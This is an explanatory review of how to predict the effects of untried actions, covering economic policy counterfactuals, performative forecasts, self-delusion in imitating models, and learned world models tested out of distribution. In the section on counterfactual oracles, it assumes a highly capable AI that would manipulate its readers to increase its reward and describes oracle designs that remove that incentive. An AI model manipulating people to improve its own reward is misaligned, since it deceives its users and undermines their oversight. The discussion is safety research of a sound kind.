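In 1997 Mexico's Progresa programme began a large randomised experiment that gave poor families cash if, among other conditions, their children went to school. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used the experiment in 2006 to test a structural model of how families choose between school and other activities. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) compared the model's predictions with those of five standard machine-learning methods that contained no theory of how families decide.

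All five had smaller average errors than the structural model when predicting attendance one period ahead. Across eight groups of children, the largest error of any machine-learning method was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. Chen concludes that the policy did little, if anything, to undermine predictive models.

Over longer periods the structural model did better. Its errors stayed within 10 points, while some of the machine-learning errors reached 30. A long simulation also has to predict family income and pregnancies, and mistakes in these accumulate. Only 13% of households in the training data had a pregnancy, so a method that always predicted no pregnancy would be right 87% of the time but miss every new child. The structural model's restrictions on what families could choose seem to have kept its errors from growing as large.

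The comparison covers only one programme and predates today's AI systems. Chen left out deep neural networks because the dataset was too small. The easiest groups to predict were young children, nearly all of whom went to school anyway. Families in particular villages received the cash, and they could respond without guessing what a central bank would do next. The result is good evidence that a model can predict responses to a new incentive without a theory of behaviour, but weak evidence about policies that work mainly by changing expectations.

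### Models built from preferences and technology

The best-known response to Lucas was to model the decisions behind the coefficients. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published an influential early version in 1982, and central banks now use its descendants, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. A simple example has three equations, with every variable measured as a deviation from its normal level:

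output<sub>t</sub> = output<sub>t+1</sub> − (1/γ) × (interest rate<sub>t</sub> − inflation<sub>t+1</sub>)

inflation<sub>t</sub> = κ × output<sub>t</sub> + β × inflation<sub>t+1</sub>

interest rate<sub>t</sub> = φ × inflation<sub>t</sub>

The values for t + 1 are what people expect. In the first equation, households put off spending when interest rates are high, and γ measures how reluctant they are to wait. In the second, firms raise prices when demand is high (κ) or when they expect inflation (β). The third is the central bank's rule. To test a different rule, an economist changes φ, keeps γ, κ and β the same, and solves the equations again, assuming everybody understands the new rule.

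Economists therefore use a theory of behaviour in place of an experiment. Their answers are only as reliable as the theory, and the numbers it treats as fixed may change. For example, κ depends on how often firms change their prices, and they would probably change them more often under a rule that allowed high inflation. Haavelmo's remark that autonomy is relative applies here too.

These models have had a mixed record. One that the European Central Bank uses for the eurozone can forecast about as well as purely statistical models, according to the bank's analysts. But forecasting well doesn't establish that a model will correctly predict the effects of untried policies, as Lucas had argued about the older models. Like most other models of the time, the DSGE models in use before 2008 didn't predict the financial crisis. Many of them included little or no description of banks.

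### Small departures from usual policy

A planner can sometimes still use the old coefficients. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, assume that people must infer the current policy regime from what the central bank does. If an action looks like normal variation, people will not conclude that the regime has changed, so their behaviour will stay roughly as it was in the data.

The residents who clear their drains because they can't rely on the pumps would reason similarly. Suppose a resident hears the pumps on half of all days, and gives a 2% chance that the city has started running them every day. Each further day of pumping doubles the odds that it has. After three days in a row, the resident puts the chance at about 14%, after six at 57%, and after ten at 95%. The city could pump for three days without changing the residents' habits much, but not for a month. During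 the 20-day shutdown considered earlier, residents might likewise start clearing their drains more often well before the end, and the shutdown would look safer than it would have been without that extra work.

Leeper and Zha simulate a central bank that usually lets the money supply grow by about 3% a year but sometimes switches to a regime of 13%. They compare the direct effect of an action, with beliefs about the regime held fixed, with the further effect that comes from people changing their minds. The table shows both effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the usual direct effect:

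| Change in money growth | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Small boost every month for four years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| The same, at half the size | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Boost 12 times as large, for four months only | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Small boost for four years, but the other regime is only 9.4% (and the usual one 6.4%) | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The length of an intervention can matter more than its size. The boosts in the first and third rows add the same total stimulus. The brief, enormous boost convinces people that the regime has changed, but they change their minds back when it stops. The small, lasting boost gradually convinces them for good, and their new belief cancels the whole gain in output.

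Their rule of thumb is to trust the old coefficients if the direct effect is well below two standard deviations. The last row shows that the rule can raise a false alarm, because people who suspect a switch have little reason to act differently when the two regimes are similar. Leeper and Zha also found that many of the changes the Fed routinely considers pass the test, and that such changes can still have a noticeable effect on the economy.

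This approach treats ordinary changes in policy as small experiments. It is useful for deciding next quarter's interest rate, but by design it can't evaluate a policy that people are meant to notice.

### Building a new rule out of old surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that economists can sometimes use past policy surprises to answer questions about a completely new rule. To do so, they need to know how the economy responded to surprise changes in current policy and to news about future policy.

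A two-year example with invented numbers shows how this works. An oil shock raises inflation by 2 points in both years. The central bank's rule is to raise interest rates by one point for each point of inflation, so rates rise by 2 points as well. What would have happened if the rule had been two points for each point of inflation? Suppose past data show that:

- a surprise one-point rise in this year's rate lowers this year's inflation by 0.5 points
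- news that next year's rate will be one point higher lowers inflation by 0.5 points in both years

Let a be the extra rise in this year's rate and b the extra rise in next year's, which the bank announces now. The new rule has to hold in both years:

2 + a = 2 × (2 − 0.5a − 0.5b)

2 + b = 2 × (2 − 0.5b)

The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 1. Under the new rule, inflation would have been 1.25 points in the first year and 1.5 in the second.

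Now suppose the economist has measured only the effect of surprises. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed a method in 1995 for this situation, which makes the new rule hold by adding a fresh surprise every year. It gives a different answer:

| | Rate, year 1 | Rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New rule, from surprises and news | 2.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
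| New rule, from surprises alone | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last row is wrong about the first year because people in that case still expect the old rule to apply in the second year, so they don't adjust in advance to the larger rate rise that is coming. A single surprise this year can't fix this, because the economist would have one number to choose and two equations to satisfy. A rule that has to hold for 20 quarters generally requires 20 different kinds of policy news, each with a different effect on the path of interest rates.

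McKay and Wolf prove that the method gives the right answer in any model that meets two main conditions. The first is that policy affects people only through the path of interest rates they expect. If they expect 2.5% and then 3%, they must behave the same way whether a rule or a series of announcements created that expectation. Many DSGE models satisfy this condition, and an economist who relies on it doesn't have to decide which of those models is true.

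Lucas's own model of sellers who see only their own prices does not satisfy this condition, because the policy rule affects how the sellers interpret a price rise. The condition would also fail if people took a rise in interest rates as a sign that the central bank knew something bad about the economy.

The second condition is linearity. Doubling a rate rise must double its effect, a cut must have the opposite effect to a rise, and neither effect may depend on whether the economy is in a boom or a slump. Linearity allows economists to add the measured effects together. It is a reasonable approximation for small changes around a normal level, but McKay and Wolf say their method is poorly suited to changes in that level, such as a new inflation target. The previous section's example, a move from 2% to 4% inflation, is such a change.

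Nobody has measured 20 kinds of policy news, so McKay and Wolf use two well-known series of surprises in American monetary policy. The surprises in Christina and David Romer's series tend to have short-lived effects on interest rates, while those in Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi's move rates more gradually. With only two series, no combination satisfies a new rule exactly, so McKay and Wolf choose the one that comes closest. For a shock to investment that faded fairly quickly, they could closely imitate several rules, including one that keeps total spending in the economy on target, but not a rule that keeps interest rates fixed. Doing the same for a longer-lasting shock would require evidence about longer-lasting policy changes.

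These surprises stand in for randomised experiments. Like the power cuts in the pump example, they are useful only if they are unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome.

### Choosing between imperfect answers

Economists can now choose between a counterfactual in which policy surprises people each period and one in which people learn the whole policy path at the start. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, shows how to estimate both with simple regressions. The first is most credible for moderate changes over a short time, because people will suspect that the policy regime has changed if the surprises are large and always in the same direction. The second avoids this problem but usually needs more kinds of policy news.

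Wang applies the first kind to the inflation that followed the pandemic, asking what would have happened if American interest rates had started to rise in November 2021 instead of February 2022. Inflation would have been lower, and output would have fallen further and for longer. A longer change has larger effects on both, but it also increases the risk that people would have noticed it and behaved differently.

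Even a valid method gives uncertain numbers. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 1 point, and its best estimate is that each point on interest rates lowers inflation by 0.5. A bank that treats the estimate as exact will raise rates by 2 points. But if the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared miss is

(1 − 0.5 × 2)² + (0.5 × 2)² = 1

This is no better than doing nothing, which is certain to miss by 1 point. Raising rates by 1 point halves the expected squared miss, to 0.5.

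Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study this problem for whole paths of interest rates. In their simulations, a rule that allows for uncertainty almost always does better than one that treats the estimates as exact. They also calculate the path each rule would have recommended to the Fed at the start of 2006. If policy works through surprises, both paths are much higher than the rates the Fed set, but following them would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which is hard to believe. If the Fed announces its path in advance, the rule that allows for uncertainty gives a moderate rise and then a cut. The path from the rule that treats the estimates as exact changes shape and even direction between the two cases.

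So the answer can depend heavily on what people know about the policy, even with the same data. Kitagawa and Martinalli also point out that a policymaker who will decide again later has a reason to experiment, because today's interest rate affects how much the bank will know tomorrow. A policymaker who bases each decision only on the current evidence ignores this benefit.

### Promises that nobody has made before

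The hardest questions are about lasting changes with no close precedent. A planner in the flood city could try McKay and Wolf's approach by announcing, on different occasions, that the pumps would run all this week, or all next week, or for a week next month. After each announcement, the city would measure how much less often residents cleared their drains. Adding up the responses would give an estimate of the effect of promising to run the pumps every day from now on.

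This works if the response to a permanent promise is the sum of the responses to the weekly ones. But residents who would skip one cleaning if promised a week of pumping might sell their tools and pave over the drains if promised pumping permanently. No announcement about a single week would cause that, so we can't use records of such announcements to estimate how likely it is.

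## When the model's own output affects the outcome

A flood forecast, like an announcement about the pumps, can change what residents do about their drains. If people act on the forecast, it becomes one of the causes of what happens next. A model that learns to predict experts' actions and then carries out the actions it predicts also affects what happens next. Both kinds of model make errors if they treat their own output as an observation instead of an intervention.

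### Two doors and a prize

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of these games, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

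The model learns that the expert opens each door half the time and always finds the prize. If the expert opens door 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize behind 1 | expert opens 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Now the model plays the game itself, choosing as it predicts the expert would. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a door at random, say door 1. If it then puts its own choice into the same formula, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being behind door 1. If it had picked door 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to door 2 instead. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion.

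In a structural causal model of the game, the equation for the expert's choice contains the location of the prize. That equation doesn't apply to a random choice by the model, so the choice has to enter as do(open 1):

P(prize behind 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize behind 1) = 0.5

A program that imitated the city's pump operators without seeing the rain would have the same problem. If it counted its own random decision as evidence, then on days when it turned the pumps on, it would put the chance of heavy rain at 90% and the chance of a flood at 36.5%. The correct figures are 50% and 22.5%.

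The error can grow over repeated choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 75% of the time and another 25%, and experts who know which is better play it 90% of the time. A model that imitates them plays machine A and loses. If it treats its choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds that A is the better machine by nine and the loss divides them by three, so the odds triple overall. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the odds fall to a third of what they were.

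Ortega and colleagues simulated a larger version of this, with three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, playing it 19 times in one of them. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and mostly played the best one by the end of every run.

Language models can make this mistake with their own text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model lacks the information to identify the author of a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model then treats the name as good evidence and continues writing about Maxwell's paper.

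The problem disappears if the model's input includes everything that guided the expert. If the input gives the prize's location, the model's own choice adds no information about it, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The problem is small if later observations soon reveal the hidden fact, for instance if the frog croaks. Conditioning is also correct if the choice determines where the prize goes, as when a host puts it behind whichever door the player picks. The model therefore needs information about the causal order to select the right calculation.

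### Training a model on its own choices

Ortega and colleagues suggest keeping the expert available during training. The model picks a door, the expert shows which door was right, and the model learns from the correction while the game continues from the model's choice. Records of past games can't replace the expert. If the model picks door 2 in a game where the expert opened door 1, the record doesn't include what would have happened next. Games in which the expert opened door 2 don't fill this gap, however many are recorded, because the prize was behind door 2 in all of them.

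Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes the delusions, even without an expert. After the model has opened doors at random in many games, its data show that it finds the prize half the time.

They also describe a related mistake about the model's own *future* choices. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model that chooses as past winners did will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win, because every winner who started with a diamond did so.

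The model's prediction is accurate for the players in its data but not for its own play. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. A planner can avoid this problem by asking for the outcome of a complete policy, P(y | do(π)), because the answer then doesn't depend on how other people would have finished the plan.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

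Publishing an answer is an action, even for a system that only answers questions. Suppose the training data include analysts' forecasts of bank runs, and the analysts had seen financial accounts that are missing from the data. In those data, a published forecast of 90% was a sign that the bank was in trouble. If a predictor treated its own answer of 90% as the same sign, it would repeat the mistake from the door example, because its answer may frighten depositors but doesn't change the bank's existing accounts.

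Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. (The Lucas critique is about a related effect, in which people respond to a policy.)

For a predictor that publishes its answers, Bengio and colleagues state a consistency condition. Let y be a run on a bank and x what the predictor knows about the bank. A forecast q is consistent if

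q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q))

So q must still be the predictor's answer after it allows for the effect of publishing q. The number of consistent forecasts depends on how people respond:

| Response to the forecast | Probability of a run after forecast q | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A high forecast starts a panic | 0.1 if q is below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| A high forecast makes the government guarantee deposits | 0.9 if q is below 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | None |
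| A higher forecast frightens more depositors | 0.1 + 0.8q | 0.5 |

In the panic example, either forecast comes true if the predictor publishes it. In the guarantee example, any forecast below 0.5 is too low and any forecast from 0.5 up is too high. In the last example, solving q = 0.1 + 0.8q gives q = 0.5.

Economists worried about the problem in the guarantee example long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it. If the probability of a run changes continuously with the forecast, at least one such forecast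 always exists. The guarantee example has none because the probability jumps at 0.5.

Perdomo proves that random forecasts can get around such jumps. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. Runs follow 90% of the 0.49 forecasts and 10% of the 0.51 forecasts, so both the average forecast and the overall frequency of runs are 50%. The forecasts pass any test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly the same number. But they are little use to a depositor, who would be better off knowing how often runs follow each forecast.

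A forecaster can sometimes reach a consistent answer by retraining. In the last example, a forecast of 0.1 leads to runs 18% of the time, a forecast of 0.18 leads to runs 24.4% of the time, and with further retraining both the forecast and the frequency of runs approach 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if outcomes are not too sensitive to the forecast and the measure of error is well behaved. In the guarantee example, the forecast would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

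### Consistent forecasts can be bad ones

The consistent forecast of 0.5 has an obvious drawback, since a forecast of 0 would lead to a run only 10% of the time. It isn't even the most accurate forecast. In this example the expected squared error of a forecast q, allowing for its effect, is

0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q²

The error is 0.25 at q = 0.5, the largest value for any forecast, and 0.1 at both q = 0 and q = 1. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can match the observed frequencies perfectly and still have the worst possible error, because other forecasts would have made the outcome easier to predict.

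*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why the consistent answer is easier for forecasters to find than the most accurate one. They can check 0.5 by publishing it repeatedly and counting how often the event happens. To learn that 0 has a smaller error, they also need to know how people respond to other forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two answers are close when people respond weakly enough.

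The errors at 0 and 1 are equal, so a system that learned to minimise its error after publication would not favour the forecast that rarely leads to a run. LawZero wants to avoid this kind of danger by making training ignore consequences.

People often want a forecast to help prevent the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about warnings of future risks. Schools predict which pupils will drop out in order to help them, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, expect the predictions of an effective early-warning system to be partly self-negating. In the guarantee example, a forecast of 0.9 saves the bank even though it is badly wrong about what follows.

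### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One way to remove the predictor's influence is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call a system that answers such questions a counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume the system is extremely capable and would manipulate its readers if this increased its reward.

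One oracle design hides the answer from everyone on a small, random share of occasions. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Influencing readers therefore can't increase its reward, and the best answer it can give is the outcome expected when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world, with the reward depending only on the copy in which nobody sees the answer.

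The method works only for questions that the automatic process can score. If people ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. People also can't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second one influences. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides the answer only inside the system's planning model. No real answers are lost this way, but the result then depends on whether that model correctly represents a world without them.

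The main objection is that this forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it, but people ask for forecasts because they intend to use them. For their own experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 on its own received a prediction of 6 and then earned 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. With more training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

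Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A government deciding whether to guarantee deposits needs to know the risk if it does nothing and nobody warns depositors, which is what the oracle estimates. A depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive the morning's news needs an estimate that includes the effect of that news. A world where nobody reads the forecast may also become more unusual as people come to rely on the oracle. If depositors expect a forecast every morning, a morning without one might cause a run.

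### LawZero's rules for published answers

A better reply to the objection is to ask about both worlds. Fornasiere and colleagues would train their predictor on questions about what would happen if it gave the answer q, for many values of q, regardless of what it would really have said. Bengio and colleagues represent the published answer as a separate variable, which do() can set to any number or to no answer.

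Each of these questions has a single correct answer under the posterior, even in the panic and guarantee examples. The system has to choose between forecasts only when it publishes one, and ordinary code outside the predictor makes that choice. Bengio and colleagues require that code to follow explicit rules that people can audit. For example, it may select the consistent forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which in the panic example is 0.1.

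If no forecast is consistent, the code can publish the one that comes closest. In the guarantee example this is 0.5, which is still 40 percentage points too high. The code can also withhold an answer. Suppose the risk of a run is 0.1 when the predictor publishes nothing. In the table's last example, publishing 0.5 raises the log-odds of a run by about 2.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the only consistent forecast.

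Fornasiere and colleagues mention another possible rule, which is to ignore consequences and pick the answer that commits the least about the future. If this means the least confident answer, the rule doesn't separate 0.1 from 0.9 in the panic example, because they are equally confident. Accuracy doesn't separate them either, since both forecasts come true. Whoever writes the rule is deciding whether the bank is likely to fail, so the choice belongs with a planner who is accountable for it. LawZero's design at least makes that decision visible to people.

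### Learning effects from data that predate the predictor

All these remedies except the original counterfactual oracle require knowing how people respond to each possible answer. The table gave those responses, but a real predictor has to learn them. Its first training data can contain responses to other people's forecasts, but not to its own answers.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when such records are enough. The records must at least include the forecasts, which many datasets leave out. Even then, the forecasts' effect on outcomes is not identifiable in general if the old forecasts followed a fixed formula. If an agency always published 0.8 for banks with heavy losses and 0.1 for the rest, nobody can tell from its records whether the losses or the forecasts caused the runs. Similarly, if operators always pump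 in heavy rain, a flood log has no record of heavy rain without pumping.

They find three situations in which the data can separate the two effects:

- The old forecasts contained some random variation, perhaps noise that the forecaster added to protect privacy.
- The forecasts came as grades. Two banks on either side of a cut-off are nearly alike but have different grades, so a jump in runs at the cut-off reveals the effect of the grade. Applying the result to other banks requires the further assumption that the grade affects them equally.
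- The forecasting formula was more complicated than the direct effect of the bank's condition. If losses raise the risk in a straight line but the forecasts rose with the square of losses, any curve in the data must come from the forecasts. This assumes that researchers know the direct effect is a straight line.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions by adding simulated responses to census data. They found that including the old forecasts as an input improved predictions after the forecasting rule changed if any one of the three conditions held, but made predictions worse if none did and the old forecasts came from a fixed formula. The researchers recommend small changes to a forecasting rule, because larger ones depend more heavily on the assumptions.

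Bengio and colleagues assume that every future mechanism has a counterpart in the past. If a powerful AI system replaces a bank analyst, people's past responses to trusted experts are a reasonable candidate for that counterpart, but depositors may trust the new system more than they ever trusted an analyst. Suppose the old records show that the risk of a run is 0.1 + 0.3q, where q is the published forecast. The consistent forecast is then about 0.14. If depositors instead respond to the new system according to 0.1 + 0.8q, publishing 0.14 leads to runs about 21% of the time, and the consistent forecast is 0.5.

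The predictor could include trust as a latent variable and estimate how it affects people's responses. This is sensible if people's trust in past forecasters varied widely. If people trust the new system more or less than any past forecaster, the answer depends on a theory of trust that the old records can't test. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating questions about the predictor's own answers "remains an open problem".

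Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which a prediction affects its outcome, and adding the results to the training data. These would be real experiments and could teach the predictor to distinguish a forecast as evidence from a forecast as a cause, but they would be less informative about how millions of depositors respond to a warning. LawZero could also add the effects of early published answers to the data for a later training run. Varying some of those answers at random would make their effects easier to identify, but would require giving some people deliberately altered forecasts. That may be acceptable for estimates of traffic delays, but it would be hard to justify for bank runs.

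## How learned world models perform outside their training data

When a planner queries a learned world model about an action or a state that its training data didn't contain, the model has to extrapolate. A predictor that has never published a forecast is in a similar position when it predicts how depositors will respond to its first one. With robots and simulated worlds, researchers can carry out the action and compare the result with the prediction, and several teams did so in 2025 and 2026.

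### When recorded actions show the effects of acting

Most of these models take an action as input and predict what follows. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives two conditions for the prediction to also be correct when a planner intervenes by choosing the action: no hidden cause may influence both the action and the outcome, and the training data must cover the actions and states in question.

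*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves that a hidden cause leaves an error that more passive data can't remove. Apart from the error due to chance, the squared error is at least the square of the difference between what usually follows the action and what the action causes. For the pumps, that difference is 0.365 − 0.225 = 0.14 when they are on and 0.45 − 0.17 = 0.28 when they are off.

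The error can also spread through a system. If an agent handling a shop's orders mispredicts what its action will do to a payment, it may then mispredict the shipment. When Song and Cai increased the influence of the hidden cause from zero to one in a simulation, the squared error of a model that had learned only typical sequences of events rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal diagram stayed at about 0.040. The gap between two such models roughly halved when the visible data contained more information about the hidden cause.

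Song and Cai also tested language-model agents on 134 simulated household tasks. Agents with a world model of typical sequences succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 42% for agents with no world model. Song and Cai's method, which records what follows each action and checks planned actions against those records, reached 50%. These results don't isolate the effect of hidden causes, because the method also changes how the agent chooses actions. Giving the agent the true causal diagram without the rest of the method raised success only to 43%.

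### Combinations of actions that nobody has tried

Madapathi studies the other problem, missing examples, in simulated systems with no hidden cause of the actions. Each system has 10 or 20 variables with random causal links. On about half of the 10,000 training steps, the simulation sets one randomly chosen variable to a random value, so the models learn from experiments. A planner uses each model to choose among six actions. It simulates three steps ahead, rejects any action that would push a safety variable past its limit, and does nothing if it rejects them all.

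The table gives the rate of unsafe choices on a scale where 0 is a planner that knows the true equations and 1 is a planner that expects its actions to have no effect:

| System and action | Model with a separate equation for each variable | Best model without this structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, sets one (as in training) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, sets two at once | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, sets one (as in training) | 0.41 | 0.53 |
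| 20 variables, sets two at once | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row is small enough to be noise. Structure helps more when the system is larger or the action combines two changes that the model has only seen separately. A structured model of the flood city could learn one equation for the pumps and another for a floodgate, then replace both to predict what happens when the city uses them together. An unstructured model has to extrapolate from cases where the city used only one.

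This worked only when the equations described the right variables. When the model had to learn its own internal variables, it did worse than every unstructured model, scoring 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger ones. An instruction to set the third variable changed the model's third internal number, which didn't correspond to the third real variable. Klindt and colleagues' method can have the same problem if it learns a mixture of rain and pumping.

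Madapathi reported in an earlier version of the paper that causal structure made a planner 36 times safer, but withdrew this claim in the new version. The old test used action values outside the range in the training data, and a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, chose unsafe actions in 15.6% of cases. With values inside the range, it did so in 2%. Most of its unsafe choices in the old test therefore came from failing to extrapolate to larger numbers, so the test showed little about whether it had learned cause and effect.

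The new results also come from a setting that favours the structured model, since the simulated systems have the same form as its equations. Even a model with the true diagram scored 0.24 on the smaller systems, because it still had to learn the equations from noisy data.

### Large shocks and new rules in simulated economies

In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) runs a similar test on the kind of models central banks use. The benchmark, DSGE-Gym, treats each of eight economic models as a real economy and generates data from it. Various learners then train on the data to predict the economy's next state from its current state and the next round of shocks. Because the learners receive the shocks as inputs, almost all of their error comes from learning the wrong equations.

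The training data come from a single policy rule and shocks of ordinary size. On new data of the same kind, the learners' errors are between 0.004 and 0.08, relative to each variable's normal variation. Xu then tests the learners on shocks about five times the usual size (five-sigma shocks) and on a changed policy rule. In the simplest economy, the new rule raises government spending from about 20% to 25% of normal output and makes changes in spending last longer.

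Xu also trains each type of learner on "wide" data, which the economic model generates under larger shocks and a range of policy rules. The wide and ordinary datasets are the same size. The errors in the simplest economy are:

| Learner | Large shocks, ordinary data | Large shocks, wide data | New rule, ordinary data | New rule, wide data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
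| Simple neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |

After training on ordinary data, the most flexible learner did worst on both tests. Under large shocks, the Transformer and similar networks had errors between about 3 and 4.4 in every economy, even the European Central Bank's 230-variable model, which Xu solved in a simplified, linear form.

How much a new rule affected the learners' errors depended on how far it moved the economy from familiar conditions. When the central bank fought inflation harder, the economy stayed close to those conditions and every learner's error was about 0.2. When the government made it cheaper to start a firm, the number of firms settled at about 12.4 instead of 8.7, and errors rose to between 13 and 19, with linear regression doing worst. This may help explain why the Lucas critique mattered so much for some policy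 changes and so little for others.

Training on wide data reduced those errors from 13–19 to 0.03–0.72. But the tested rules lay inside the range of rules in the wide data, so the learners no longer had to extrapolate. The learners also became less accurate in ordinary conditions, and in the economy with new firms, wide data increased their errors under large shocks.

The economic model generated both the training data and the correct answers, so it is true by construction here. The study therefore shows the value of covering more situations, but it doesn't test whether economic theory is right. In another of Xu's tests, a linear approximation to the true model had an error of 0.80 under large shocks, about twice that of a simple neural network with no economic theory. This suggests what happens when the theory is slightly wrong. Xu also says the study lacks an important comparison with learners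 that get equally broad data from a source that doesn't use economic theory.

A city could use the same approach for storms larger than any on record by simulating them with hydraulic equations and adding the results to the training data. The model's predictions for such storms would then be about as reliable as the equations, and the city couldn't check them until a storm of that size occurred.

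### Replaying a drive under another action

Driving models usually don't use the later part of a recorded drive when predicting how the drive would have gone under another action, as in the earlier example of the red car. Zhang and colleagues replayed 186 cases in a driving simulator to measure how often this matters.

Each case had three runs. In the first run, the driver followed the original route and an event occurred, such as a car pulling out. In the second, the driver sped up, slowed down or stopped, and the event occurred exactly as before. The third run was the same as the second but without the event. A predicted video scores 1 if it matches the second run and 0 if it matches the third.

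The two driving models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 0.38 and 0.31 on average, so their videos looked more like a drive in which nothing had happened. The researchers then gave the models the rest of the original recording. Their program estimates how far away everything in the recording is and works out how it would look from the car's new position. The driving model then fills in whatever the original camera couldn't see. This raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining.

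Nearly all of the improvement came from the recording. Pasting the shifted footage over the original prediction alone gave scores of 0.68 and 0.67, and the driving models mainly made the result look cleaner. So the models had lacked evidence about this drive, which more training on other drives would not have supplied.

The method covers only one second of driving, and the other vehicles follow a fixed script. Over a longer period, another driver might brake because the first car had sped up, and the original recording would not show that reaction.

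### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Most video doesn't record actions in a form a robot could use. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from such video before it sees any robot data. They hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict a compressed description of the hidden parts instead of every pixel. They note that, after this stage, the model's predictions don't directly account for the effects of an agent's actions.

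They then froze that network and trained a second one on under 62 hours of video of a remote-controlled robot arm. This network took each movement of the arm as input and predicted the description of the next frame. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal, tries many movements in the model, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It makes one movement, then plans again.

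The researchers tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on the full set of recordings that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Imitation with Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
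| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, V-JEPA 2 also received pictures of two intermediate steps. Its success also depended on the camera's position. The robot's base was often out of view, which made it hard to infer the direction of a movement, so the researchers tried several camera positions before choosing one.

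This is good evidence that passive data can support planning. The model never chose an action during training, so even the 62 hours are passive data. But that data includes the arm's movements, even in failed attempts, and the arm moves the same way whatever the operator's reason for moving it. Hidden causes are therefore a much smaller problem than in the flood log. The internet video alone would have shown how objects and hands tend to move, but not what a given command does to this arm.

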